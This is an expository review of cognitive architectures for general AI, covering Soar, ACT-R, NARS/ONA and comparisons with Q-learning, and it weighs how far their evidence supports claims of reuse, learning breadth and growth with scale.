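# Cognitive architectures for general AI and the evidence for their generality

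## What a cognitive architecture is and what its builders claim

A cognitive architecture is a design for a computer program's memories, learning, reasoning and action that stays the same across tasks. People add knowledge about particular tasks, or the program learns it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and psychology have built such designs since the 1970s. Some wanted a theory of the human mind, and others wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Many of the demonstrations use small problems, such as block stacking, board games and simple mazes, and people who agree on the results still disagree on what they prove. Much of that disagreement comes from the word "general", which can refer to at least three different claims.

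### Fixed design and added knowledge

A short program can solve puzzles by search without containing anything specific to one puzzle. It keeps a list of the positions it has already seen, looks up which moves are legal, makes one, checks whether the puzzle is finished, and backs up when it runs out of new positions to try. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides neighboring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The program can solve either puzzle when given its rules, with no change to the code. In this example, the search loop and the list are the architecture, and each set of rules is content.

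Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, give the formula "BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE x CONTENT". An architecture with no content does nothing. They add that what counts as architecture depends on one's point of view. A word processor is a fixed architecture to someone writing a book chapter, but content to the computer running it. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares an architecture to a building, whose floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while the furniture and people change. Soar, one of the oldest and most widely used architectures, makes this division in its software. According to Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, every Soar agent runs on the same C and C++ code, which the people who build agents never edit.

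Designer's knowledge is whatever people build into a program for a task. It includes rules and symbols, and less visible things such as the list of permitted actions or a setting that somebody tuned until the program worked. In the puzzle example, the designer supplied most of what the program needed by deciding that a position is an arrangement of tiles and a move is a slide. A program that had to work this out from camera images would face a much harder problem.

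### Newell's programme and the AGI community

The word "architecture" came from computer engineering, where it refers to the instructions and capabilities that a machine offers programmers. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worked on both computers and the human mind. *In Search of Insight*, a memoir by his former student Rosenbloom (2025), gives him a central part in bringing the term into the study of the mind. According to Lehman and colleagues, Newell complained that this field produced microtheories. One explained why certain sentences confuse readers and another how long people take to move a pointer to a target, but nobody had to make the two fit together, even though a single mind produces both behaviours. Newell called the alternative a unified theory of cognition, argued for it in the William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987, and published a book under that name in 1990.

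In the late 1970s, Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University tried to build a rule-based system that would learn job-shop scheduling from instructions in English. The project went badly. Rosenbloom, who worked on it, recalls one paper about the plans and one retrospective, with no paper of results in between. Soar later took up the questions the project had left open. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird distinguishes the two best-known architectures by their main purpose, which is modelling human behaviour for ACT-R and building general agents for Soar. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) describes a similar split in the rest of the field over more than 40 years, between systems that reproduce only certain aspects of cognition and AGI projects that try to reproduce as much of it as possible.

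Researchers who openly pursue AGI have held their own meeting, the AGI Conference, since 2008. Rosenbloom enjoys it because people there still value exploration, though he concedes that much of the work "strays from what is considered academically respectable". He says a separate label protects young ideas from fields that now expect proofs and controlled experiments, but also carries a danger of insularity. That danger matters when weighing the evidence for these designs, because a design can win a following in such a community before anyone has tested it rigorously.

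### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from trial and error and is not committed to modelling human thought. The RL and cognitive architecture communities overlap. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, for example, gave a keynote at the 2025 AGI Conference.

In RL, the agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each step it receives an observation, such as a board position or a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The designer decides what earns reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much as possible over time.

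A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, usually with a discount so that distant rewards count for less. It lets the agent prefer a move that brings no immediate reward but leads to larger rewards later. A world model lets the agent predict what its actions will lead to, so it can try out a plan in simulation before acting instead of having to learn from what actually happens.

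Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard method that needs no world model. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number, *Q(s, a)*, for every situation *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

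Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *γ* is the discount and *α* sets how far the estimate moves at each correction. Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step, with *γ* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.25. Its current estimate for going right from some square is 4. It goes right, receives −1, and lands on a square whose best action has a value of 10. The new estimate based on this step is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. This is 4 more than the old estimate, so the table entry rises by a quarter of 4, from 4 to 5. Over many visits, high values spread backwards from the exit towards the entrance. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries another, in case the table is wrong.

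Researchers disagree on whether reinforcement learning (RL) should count as a cognitive architecture, as Soar does. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) includes RL among the candidate AGI architectures. Under its definition, an architecture fixes the workflow and the kinds of knowledge that may exist, but leaves the knowledge itself open. The paper's example is a doctor who always observes, decides, treats and evaluates, but whose understanding of diseases changes with every few patients. Q-learning fits this definition well enough because its update rule is fixed while its table changes. Langley would object because he reserves the term for designs built on symbolic structures. He also expects little from gradual statistical learning because people share it with rats, pigeons and insects. The broader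 definition is more useful for comparing evidence, since researchers on both sides make claims about generality and test them on similar problems.

### How many there are, and what people have done with them

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) combined 17 surveys, catalogues and search results and found 195 named architectures. They estimated the true number at around 300. The previous large survey, in 2010, had covered 26. They then kept the 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still in development as of 2016, with a publication, website update or code change within the past year. Only a small number pursued AGI as an explicit goal, and 19 had no learning mechanism.

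The 84 architectures had produced more than 900 projects. Over a third of them replicated psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter were in robotics. The rest ranged from board games and language processing to simulated soldiers and air traffic controllers. The settings often made the tasks easier. Robots that searched for objects typically looked for something brightly coloured, like a red ball, and in one Soar project the objects carried printed barcodes.

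Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most of the architectures could not carry abilities or accumulated knowledge over to new tasks. Each task had a separate model, parameter settings or knowledge base. Among the few exceptions was a simulated-neuron architecture that performed eight unrelated tasks without a reset. Publications also often left it unclear whether an ability came from the architecture or from code written for a particular project. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perception system that Soar itself lacks. Direct comparison was nearly impossible because different groups rarely replicated the same experiment. The Tower of Hanoi was the only task that several architectures had in common, and even there the groups used different human data. The count of 900 projects is therefore a good measure of how often people have managed to build something with these architectures,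 but weak evidence of how much any one system can do.

Those findings describe the field before large language models, and the survey excluded deep learning on the grounds that it did not yet form a unified framework. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) later applied the vocabulary of cognitive architectures to language-model agents, in which a large language model runs in a loop with memory and tools so that it can act over many steps.

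Assessments of the older designs have changed less. In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) writes that most systems built on them still handle only limited classes of tasks, because they contain so little knowledge, much of it coded by hand. He judges the architectures richer in mechanisms than language models, but the finished systems far narrower. He also sees essentially no success in developing useful benchmarks for them, which he attributes to each architecture being incomplete in its own way. Rosenbloom helped to create Soar, so these criticisms go against his own interest. In his memoir he adds that researchers have held several workshops on how to evaluate such work rigorously and that none truly succeeded.

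### Why the test problems are so small

A toy problem is a small, closed task with simple rules that researchers use to demonstrate or study a method. Typical examples are a gridworld, in which an agent moves between squares on a board, and Pong, the early video game with two paddles and a ball. Researchers like toy problems because they are easy to control. They can often work out the best possible play and compare the agent with it, run thousands of trials overnight, and change one part of the program at a time to see what it contributes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that researchers seldom aim to master the game itself and usually treat it as a step towards similar but harder problems. They also note that a simulated agent is cheaper than a robot and breaks less often.

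However, a toy problem may leave out the hard part. Laird explains Soar with a blocks task in which one rule proposes moving any clear block that sits on another block onto the table. The rule works because the program already has symbols for "block", "clear" and "on". In a real kitchen, most of the effort could go into working out which things are separate objects and which of them are free to move. Success on the toy version shows that the decision machinery works once someone has supplied the right description of the world.

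### Three claims in one word

The weakest sense of "general" is *reuse*, meaning that the same software serves many tasks once people have added knowledge for each. *Learning breadth* requires one unchanged configuration to learn many different tasks, including some its designers never saw. *Growth with scale*, the strongest sense, requires performance to keep rising over a wide range as the system gets more experience, knowledge or computation.

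The puzzle program from the start of this section has only reuse. It handles the Eight Puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, and could handle dozens of other puzzles, but it needs someone to type in the rules for each. It keeps nothing between runs, so it does not improve with experience. More knowledge lets it handle more puzzles, but the rules of one do not help it solve another. More computation helps very little, because a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks has 3ⁿ possible positions. A machine a thousand times faster could search exhaustively through a tower only about six disks taller.

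Table-based Q-learning gets somewhat further. On a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, it needs 100 table entries, and the same code will learn a route through any maze of that size without being given one, which is a narrow form of learning breadth. But the method scales poorly. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a table treats each form as unrelated to the others.

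Builders have generally aimed at the stronger claims but documented the weakest. *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) exam ​ines Soar as a basis for general intelligence, and its worked example is multi-column subtraction. Laird describes the goal as agents whose capabilities approach those of people, and points to a wide range of robots, game characters and simulations built on one architecture. That range is good evidence of reuse. Whether it supports a stronger claim depends on whether the missing abilities require only more knowledge inside the existing designs or different designs. Langley thought in 2017 that nobody could settle this without trying. In 2025, Rosenbloom still saw no reason in principle why a cognitive architecture could not hold as much knowledge as a language model, unless the computation becomes intractable as the knowledge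 grows.

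## Rule-based architectures: Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest cognitive architectures in wide use, so they are good tests of how far a fixed design can get as people add knowledge to it. Both store skills as production rules, which pair conditions with actions. For example, a rule might close a robot's open gripper if the gripper surrounds a cup and the goal is to pick the cup up. A short-term store called working memory holds the current situation, and a rule can act when its conditions match the contents of that store. The two designs differ in what happens after a match, and their builders differ even more in what they count as success.

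### Soar's decision cycle

Soar's working memory holds goals, perceptions and intermediate results as linked symbols. Most of its rules concern operators, which are steps the agent could take, either in the world (turn left) or internally (add two numbers). In Laird's description, each decision has five phases:

1. Soar copies new data from the sensors, and anything it has just retrieved from long-term memory, into working memory.
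2. Every rule that matches fires, in parallel with the others. Some rules add useful descriptions, for example that an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or compare the ones already proposed. This goes on in waves until nothing new matches.
3. A fixed procedure reads the comparisons, which Soar calls preferences ("A is better than B", "reject C"), and selects one operator.
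4. Rules for carrying out the selected operator fire and change working memory.
5. Soar sends any resulting commands to the motors or the long-term memories, and the cycle starts again.

Many older rule-based systems select one rule and carry out its action. In Soar, a rule only counts for or against an operator, so a designer can add a rule against driving into walls without rewriting the rules that propose driving.

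Soar reaches an *impasse* when its rules propose no operator, propose several without ranking them, or select one that no rule can carry out. It responds to every impasse by opening a subgoal with its own decision cycle, where the agent can plan ahead, search its memory of facts or past events, or ask a person. Soar removes the subgoal as soon as the original decision becomes possible, even if only because someone has moved objects in the environment.

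### One puzzle, from impasse to learned rule

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, work through a position in the Eight Puzzle:

```
start      goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Seven hand-written rules define the puzzle's board, the possible moves, the effects of a move and when the puzzle is finished. Another 52 rules, which come with Soar and are not specific to any task, determine what it tries in an impasse.

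At the start, the 6 can slide down, the 7 right, or the 5 left. No rule ranks these moves, so Soar reaches an impasse, called a tie, and opens a subgoal to choose between them. To do this, it must put a value on each move. No rule gives the value of moving the 6, which causes a second impasse and a second subgoal below the first. There, Soar tries the move on an imagined copy of the board. The designers have supplied a way to score the outcome: 1 if the tile moves into its goal position, −1 if it moves out of it, and 0 otherwise. The 6 moves into its goal position and scores 1. The 7 and the 5 were already in place, so moving either of them scores −1. Soar now prefers the 6, which resolves the tie, and it makes the move on the actual board.

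Repeated over several moves, this is hill climbing, a standard search method that always takes the step that looks best. Soar needs no hill-climbing procedure, because the behavior follows from how it handles ties and one way of scoring a board. Without that score, the same mechanism produces depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it fails. If an opponent makes every other move, it produces the look-ahead that chess programs use.

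When a subgoal produces a result, Soar stores a new rule, a process called *chunking*. It keeps a record of which rules fired in the subgoal. Starting from the result (this move is worth 1), it works backwards through the record to the facts that were there before the subgoal began. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, with variables in place of the particular objects. In English, the rule from this example is roughly:

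> If Soar is evaluating a move in the Eight Puzzle, and the move slides a tile into the gap, and the gap is where that tile belongs, then the move is worth 1.

The reasoning never used the number on the tile, so the rule leaves it out and works for all eight tiles, anywhere on the board. The next time such a move comes up, Soar scores it directly instead of simulating it.

The learned rule still includes the Eight Puzzle as a condition, so it would not help with a fifteen-tile version defined under another name. It also contains nothing that the designers' rules did not already imply. Chunking makes Soar faster at what it could already work out. This fits its origin, since Rosenbloom developed chunking while modelling how people speed up with practice, a pattern known as the power law of practice.

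Soar can also learn in ways that add new information, by recording episodes and by using the Q-learning rule to tune numerical preferences from reward. But these numerical preferences only affect choices that the other preferences leave open, and someone must still write the rules that produce the reward. Langley observes that research on learning in these architectures has mostly covered routine skills and search shortcuts, and rarely how an agent acquires new categories.

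### ACT-R and the timing of memory

ACT-R is primarily a theory of human psychology. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules that run in parallel. Separate modules identify objects in view, control the hands, retrieve facts and keep track of the current goal. Each module puts its results in a buffer that holds a single item. A central set of production rules reads the buffers and changes them, for example by requesting a fact or a keypress. Only one rule fires per cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, whereas Soar fires every rule that matches. These bottlenecks are intentional, because people identify one object at a time and recall one fact at a time, and ACT-R is meant to reproduce the resulting delays.

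ACT-R calls a stored fact, such as 3 + 4 = 7, a chunk. (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) How easily a fact comes to mind depends on its activation. Part of this, the base-level activation, depends only on when the person used the fact before:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here *t_j* is the time since the *j*th use and *d* is the rate of forgetting, which most models set to 0.5. Suppose somebody used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. With *d* = 0.5, the three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1. They add up to 1.416, so *B*, the natural logarithm of the sum, is about 0.35. The most recent use supplies about 70% of the sum. If the person doesn't use the fact for another 100 seconds, the uses are 101, 110 and 200 seconds old, the sum drops to 0.266 and *B* drops to about −1.33.

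ACT-R turns these numbers into predictions about behaviour. Retrieval time is proportional to *e* to the power −*A*, where *A* is the total activation, so if nothing else changes, the fact in this example takes 5.3 times as long to recall after the wait. Recall can also fail. Its probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/s}}$$

where *τ* is a threshold and *s* is the amount of noise. With *τ* = 0 and *s* = 0.4, a typical noise setting, the chance of recalling the fact falls from about 70% to under 4%.

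The rest of the activation comes from context. A cue such as a person's name raises the activation of the facts it appears in, but the more facts it appears in, the less it raises each one. In a 1985 experiment, participants spent ten days practising sentences like "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Participants were slower when the person or place appeared in more sentences, and faster with practice. ACT-R's predicted times had a correlation of 0.986 with the measured times. The modellers fitted a fixed time for reading and responding and a scaling factor to the data, but neither can affect the correlation.

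This result concerns resemblance to people, however, and ACT-R is judged mainly on how well it fits human times and errors. A program that never forgot anything would have a better memory but would fit the human data worse. The same standard applies to models of choice. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one button lit up 90% of the time. The best policy is to settle quickly on that button and pick it every time. The ACT-R model shifts towards it gradually, with random variation, because it has to match what the participants did. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrieval threshold and the scaling factor have varied substantially from model to model, which leaves some room for tuning.

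Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on the results of 160 psychology experiments, now competes with ACT-R even at predicting human behaviour. Rosenbloom groups it with theories that cover a great deal but whose learned parameters are hard to interpret as general principles.

### The Common Model of Cognition and its brain test

Soar and ACT-R have grown more alike despite their different aims. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, an ACT-R researcher, drew on both architectures and Rosenbloom's later one, Sigma, to set out what they took to be a consensus. They presented it as a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory built from buffers, a long-term memory for facts, a procedural memory that selects actions by matching patterns, and separate systems for perception and movement. *Evaluating LLM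 Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a repeating cycle in which these parts interact.

In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model as a wiring diagram of the brain. If the model is right, the brain circuits that correspond to its parts should influence one another's activity along the routes it predicts. According to Rosenbloom, one of the model's creators, its predictions were more accurate than those of standard models from neuroscience, although it contained no task knowledge and nobody had implemented it as a program. The model could have failed this test, so the result supports the view that Soar and ACT-R divide up the mind in a sensible way. Because the test did not involve a running program, it does not show what a program with that division could do.

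### Three Soar agents

The 1986 version of Soar ran on most of AI's standard toy problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, tic-tac-toe and the missionaries-and-cannibals river crossing. The most substantial demonstration was R1-Soar, which reproduced part of an expert system called R1 using the knowledge in R1's rules. R1 worked out how to fit together the parts of a customer's computer order at Digital Equipment Corporation. It had about 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 component descriptions.

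Laird and colleagues first gave R1-Soar only the basic steps of the job, such as placing a module or moving on to the next slot. This version had 232 rules, including those that come with Soar, and finished one small order in 1,731 decision cycles, or about 29 minutes on the computers of the time. Two extra rules about which step to prefer cut this to 243 cycles, and another eight rules of advice cut it to 150, over 90% fewer than at first. A later version covered about a quarter of what R1 could do and took one to three minutes on each of 15 typical orders, roughly one and a half times as long as R1. The team thought covering the rest would be straightforward but not worth the effort. R1-Soar is good evidence that one architecture can search when it has little knowledge and act directly when it has more, although people supplied the extra knowledge in this experiment.

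TacAir-Soar is much larger, with more than 8,000 hand-written rules that capture what expert pilots know. It modelled human pilots in large military training simulations during the 1990s. Together with a sister system for helicopters, it flew every kind of US tactical air mission in simulation. The simulated pilots could change their missions and chain of command in flight while talking in standard military language. Laird's summary gives no success rates, but the exercises were much more complex than toy problems. As of 2022, the two were still the largest Soar systems built. They show that hand-written rules can produce complicated behaviour in real time, given enough work on one domain.

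Rosie, which Laird's group began in 2011, takes most of its task knowledge from a teacher instead of a programmer. The teacher explains a game in simple English while Rosie observes the board. Rosie learns the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure and any special terms, such as "captured". It is designed to generalise from a single lesson. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including Sudoku, solitaires and sliding-tile puzzles. It has also learned errands such as deliveries on mobile robots, and in simulation it has learned to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

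Rosie, a single agent that learns 60 games, comes closer to broad learning than anything else in Soar's record, but it still falls some way short. The teacher supplies the kind of content a programmer would otherwise have typed in. Rosie also starts with much built-in knowledge about language and tasks, and it cannot handle unrestricted English. Laird writes that without close human guidance it "is unable to get very far on its own", and that it cannot form new abstract concepts independently. The games are also small, and the number learned doesn't measure how well Rosie plays them. In 2022 Laird's group had only just started on a harder test, in which a single Soar agent would learn to play Atari video games from the screen image.

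Laird has also graded Soar on 15 capabilities, most of them from a list of Newell's that later became the basis of the Newell test. He gave it eight passes, five partial passes, and two fails because it lacks a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He cautions that his field tends to take a few examples of a capability as proof that an architecture has it for every task, and that on a harsher view many of the passes would be partial. He most misses the ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and grow into a capable agent without heavy supervision.

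These agents add to the already strong evidence that the architecture can be reused across tasks. Only Rosie provides evidence that it can learn a wide range of tasks, and that evidence is narrow and applies only when a teacher is present.

### The cost of matching rules and the cost of getting them

Showing that an architecture scales requires a different kind of evidence, namely that an agent keeps working at a reasonable speed and gets better as it gains rules.

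Speed was a serious worry in the late 1980s. Every new rule saves time when it applies, but the program must check its conditions on every cycle, including all those when it does not apply. Steven Minton, who worked on a planning architecture called PRODIGY, put this in a formula in 1988:

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of matching}$$

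If enough rules have negative utility, a program gets slower as it learns. This is the *utility problem*.

Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that a single learned rule could make Soar much slower. Suppose an agent plans a ten-step route across a grid, and chunking turns the plan into a rule whose conditions require that one square connects to a second, the second to a third, and so on. Each square has up to four neighbours, so the matcher may have to follow up to 4¹⁰ chains of squares, about a million, to check that rule. The original search might have looked at far fewer. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom called such rules *expensive chunks*. They proposed restricting how Soar agents describe the world, so that a symbol could have only one value for each attribute. The work of matching a rule then grows roughly in proportion to its number of conditions, but the learned rules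 are less general and the agent needs more of them.

Robert Doorenbos then studied systems with very many rules, each taking little computation to match. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) describes several Soar programs, one of which learned 113,000 rules, a record for any AI system at the time. The standard matching algorithm, Rete, saves work by remembering partial matches and updating only those that a change affects. Doorenbos found that it still slowed down as rules were added, partly because each change affected more of them. Many of these updates were pointless because another condition of the same rule had no match. Skipping them let two of the programs pass 100,000 rules without a significant slowdown.

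These results largely resolve the worry about large rule sets, at least for programs like the ones Doorenbos tested. Laird reports that Soar agents have since reacted in real time with millions, and even tens of millions, of rules, facts and episodes in memory. However, matching takes significantly more computation as working memory grows, which is one reason Soar keeps long-term facts in a separate store.

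But Doorenbos measured time, and his programs produced most of their rules by chunking. Chunks can be shortcuts to conclusions a program could already reach, so having 100,000 of them does not make it a hundred times more knowledgeable than a program with a thousand rules. Knowledge that an agent cannot derive has to come from people, data or the world, and agents have much less of this kind. The largest Soar agents have thousands of rules, although the architecture can hold millions of items. Acquiring knowledge has been harder than storing it, as it was for Cyc, the long-running project to write down common sense by hand. Nobody has shown a Soar or ACT-R agent whose ability keeps rising over a wide range as it acquires more knowledge, so the claim of growth with scale has no direct support here.

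### Language models as a source of knowledge

A large language model already contains much of the everyday knowledge that Soar agents lack, and several groups have tried to transfer it. Some use language models to write the rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) generates Soar rules from natural language, and Ganeriwala and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could translate an existing model between the two architectures. The test case was a minimal program that counts. They made six attempts in each direction with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old by the time of publication. Initial syntax-error rates were 67% going from ACT-R to Soar and 72% the other way. Experts then pointed out the mistakes and revised the prompts.

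The study reports a 100% success rate after two rounds of expert help, but also an average of 2.5 rounds for translations into Soar. These figures seem inconsistent unless they count rounds differently. Either way, the result applies to a language model working with an expert, and translating a counting program is weak evidence that the same approach would work for something like TacAir-Soar.

In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird tested an agent on learning household tasks such as tidying a kitchen. The agent asked a language model for many possible goals, checked each against what it could see and do, had the model repair the unsuitable ones, and chose among the suitable ones. It completed 77% to 94% of the task without human help, and all of it when a person could approve or reject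 its choices. The teacher mostly answers yes or no instead of explaining the task, as Rosie's teacher had to.

Full integration of language models with Soar was still at an early stage in 2025. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) gives the language model three roles in a Soar-based robot: turning speech into symbols, supplying common sense, and turning symbols back into speech. It reports that the project had done little work so far on connecting the language model to that agent. Adding a language model could relieve the shortage of knowledge that has held Soar back, but it also makes Soar's own contribution harder to judge, because much of the system's breadth would come from the language model. To separate the two contributions, researchers would need to remove Soar and test the same language model on the same tasks, an experiment known as an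 ablation.

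## Learning by uncertain reasoning: NARS and AERA

Soar and ACT-R agents are narrow because they have so little knowledge, most of which comes from people. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, regards a shortage of knowledge as the normal condition of any intelligent system. Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a logic for working under that shortage. The Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), from Kristinn Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University, starts from the same premise but learns models of cause and effect. Both groups want one system to learn many unfamiliar tasks without reprogramming, which is a claim of learning breadth.

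### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient knowledge means that many problems are new to the system, so it has neither a procedure for solving them nor training examples. Insufficient resources means that problems can arrive at any moment, often with deadlines, and the system cannot consider everything it knows about each one.

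Because of this premise, NARS has no axioms and no fixed procedure for any class of problem. Later evidence can overturn any statement, including one a programmer typed in. NARS works in small inference steps, most of which combine two statements, and picks each step according to current priorities. If it is asked the same question twice, it may reason differently and reach a different answer.

### Truth as a count of evidence

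NARS attaches two numbers to every statement. If *w*⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement and *w* is the total amount of evidence, then

$$f = \frac{w^{+}}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

where *f* is the frequency, *c* is the confidence and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a system has watched four robins and three of them came to a feeder. For the statement "robins come to feeders", *f* is 3/4 = 0.75 and *c* is 4/5 = 0.8. After 400 robins, 300 of which came, *f* is still 0.75 but *c* is 0.998. Confidence measures how well the frequency would hold up against new evidence. The second number lets NARS distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin that nobody has tossed. (The probabilistic logic in OpenCog, another AGI design, also keeps a second number for this purpose.)

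*Deduction* chains two statements that share a term:

$$f = f_1 f_2 \qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$$

In Wang's example, a system starts with "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.9. It concludes that robins are animals, with *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.81. If it also knows that Tweety is a robin, again with *c* = 0.9, it concludes that Tweety is an animal with *c* = 0.73. Confidence falls with each step, even though the system has no evidence against the conclusion.

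*Revision* pools evidence from separate sources. Suppose another source reports that Tweety is not an animal, with *f* = 0 and *c* = 0.9. By the confidence formula, *c* = 0.73 corresponds to about 2.7 pieces of evidence and *c* = 0.9 corresponds to 9. Of these 11.7 pieces, 2.7 are positive, so *f* becomes 0.23 and *c* becomes 0.92. Further steps revise the original statements too, and the frequency of "birds are animals" falls from 1 to 0.93. A contradiction in NARS only changes these values, whereas in classical logic it would imply every statement.

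NARS learns general statements from cases in the same way. From "Tweety is a robin" and "Tweety is yellow", it can conclude that robins are yellow, with a frequency *f* of 1 but a confidence *c* of only 0.45. The confidence is low because one uncertain case counts as slightly less than one piece of evidence. More yellow robins would raise the confidence, and a brown one would lower the frequency. Wang therefore regards reasoning and learning as two descriptions of one process.

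### Goals, events and limited attention

Most of the experiments use OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a redesign of the earlier OpenNARS. *OpenNARS for Applications* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2020) explains how ONA turns the logic into an agent. Inputs arrive as timestamped events. When one event soon follows another, ONA stores an implication, for example that moving the bat left when the ball is to the left brings the bat level with the ball. It adds a little negative evidence every time the condition and the action occur, and more positive evidence if the predicted result follows, so it does not have to decide how long to wait before counting a failure.

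A goal is an event that ONA tries to bring about. ONA looks up the implications that lead to the goal and ranks them by their expectation:

$$e = c\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This formula pulls poorly supported estimates towards one half. An action that worked on its only trial scores 0.75, and one that worked nine times out of ten scores 0.86, so ONA chooses the second despite its lower frequency. If the best action is good enough, ONA performs it. Otherwise, it turns the missing conditions into subgoals. In Pong, one way to hit the ball is to stop the bat when it is level with the ball. Being level then becomes a subgoal, and moving left may achieve it. At first ONA has no implications to use, so it tries random actions until it finds a reliable implication for the situation.

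ONA limits attention by holding events in a queue of fixed size. Their priority fades with time, and a new event pushes out the one with the lowest priority. Long-term memory is also fixed in size, and ONA drops the concepts it has used least often and least recently. Each step therefore takes about the same time however long the agent has been running, but the agent may forget something it will need later.

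ONA's implications don't include reward, so they remain useful when the goal changes, whereas a Q-learner would have to relearn its table. Hammer and Lofthouse ran several small demonstrations on the same default settings. In one, ONA observed a user activate two switches and then activated a third on its own. In another, it had to turn a screw without a screwdriver and worked out that it could melt and reshape a toothbrush. It found this solution within 30 inference steps, while the older OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. The designers had supplied the facts about what each object was good for, so ONA's contribution was to chain the right ones together.

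### ONA against Q-learning

In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) compared ONA with table-based Q-learning on three games. Each program had ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. Both received symbols instead of the screen image. In Space Invaders, for instance, the input was one of three symbols, indicating an enemy to the left, to the right, or aligned with the ship.

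| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large gap is in Pong with a stop action. Hammer attributes it to the Markov property, the assumption that the current situation and action determine what happens next. In this version, the bat keeps moving once it starts, and the input does not show its motion. ONA learned to use the stop action in seven of its ten runs, while the Q-learner consistently failed to learn it.

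That explanation seems incomplete. Both programs did better when Hammer removed the stop action, so a Q-learner that never used it should have scored close to 0.97. The discount factor was also only 0.1, so a reward two steps away was worth a hundredth of an immediate one, which makes a plan such as "move, then stop" hard to learn. Adding the bat's direction to the input would be an obvious remedy, but the comparison did not include that test.

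With three symbols and four actions, the Q-learner's table for Space Invaders has 12 entries. A table is adequate for a problem that small, so the near-tie is good evidence that ONA can learn simple reactions about as well as a simple RL method. The Q-learner is a weak baseline for reinforcement learning in general, because by 2022 other RL programs had been learning Atari games from screen images for years. Here the symbols were chosen in advance, so neither program had to solve the problem of perception. To keep the comparison simple, Hammer also left out the part of ONA that reasons about categories and relations, which is much of what distinguishes NARS from a table of counts.

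*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) compared ONA with Q-learning on harder tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection for testing RL programs, using ten runs of 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi passenger to a destination and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Its advantage was clearest on slippery ice, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. An earlier version, *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022), reported the same split from a single run per task.

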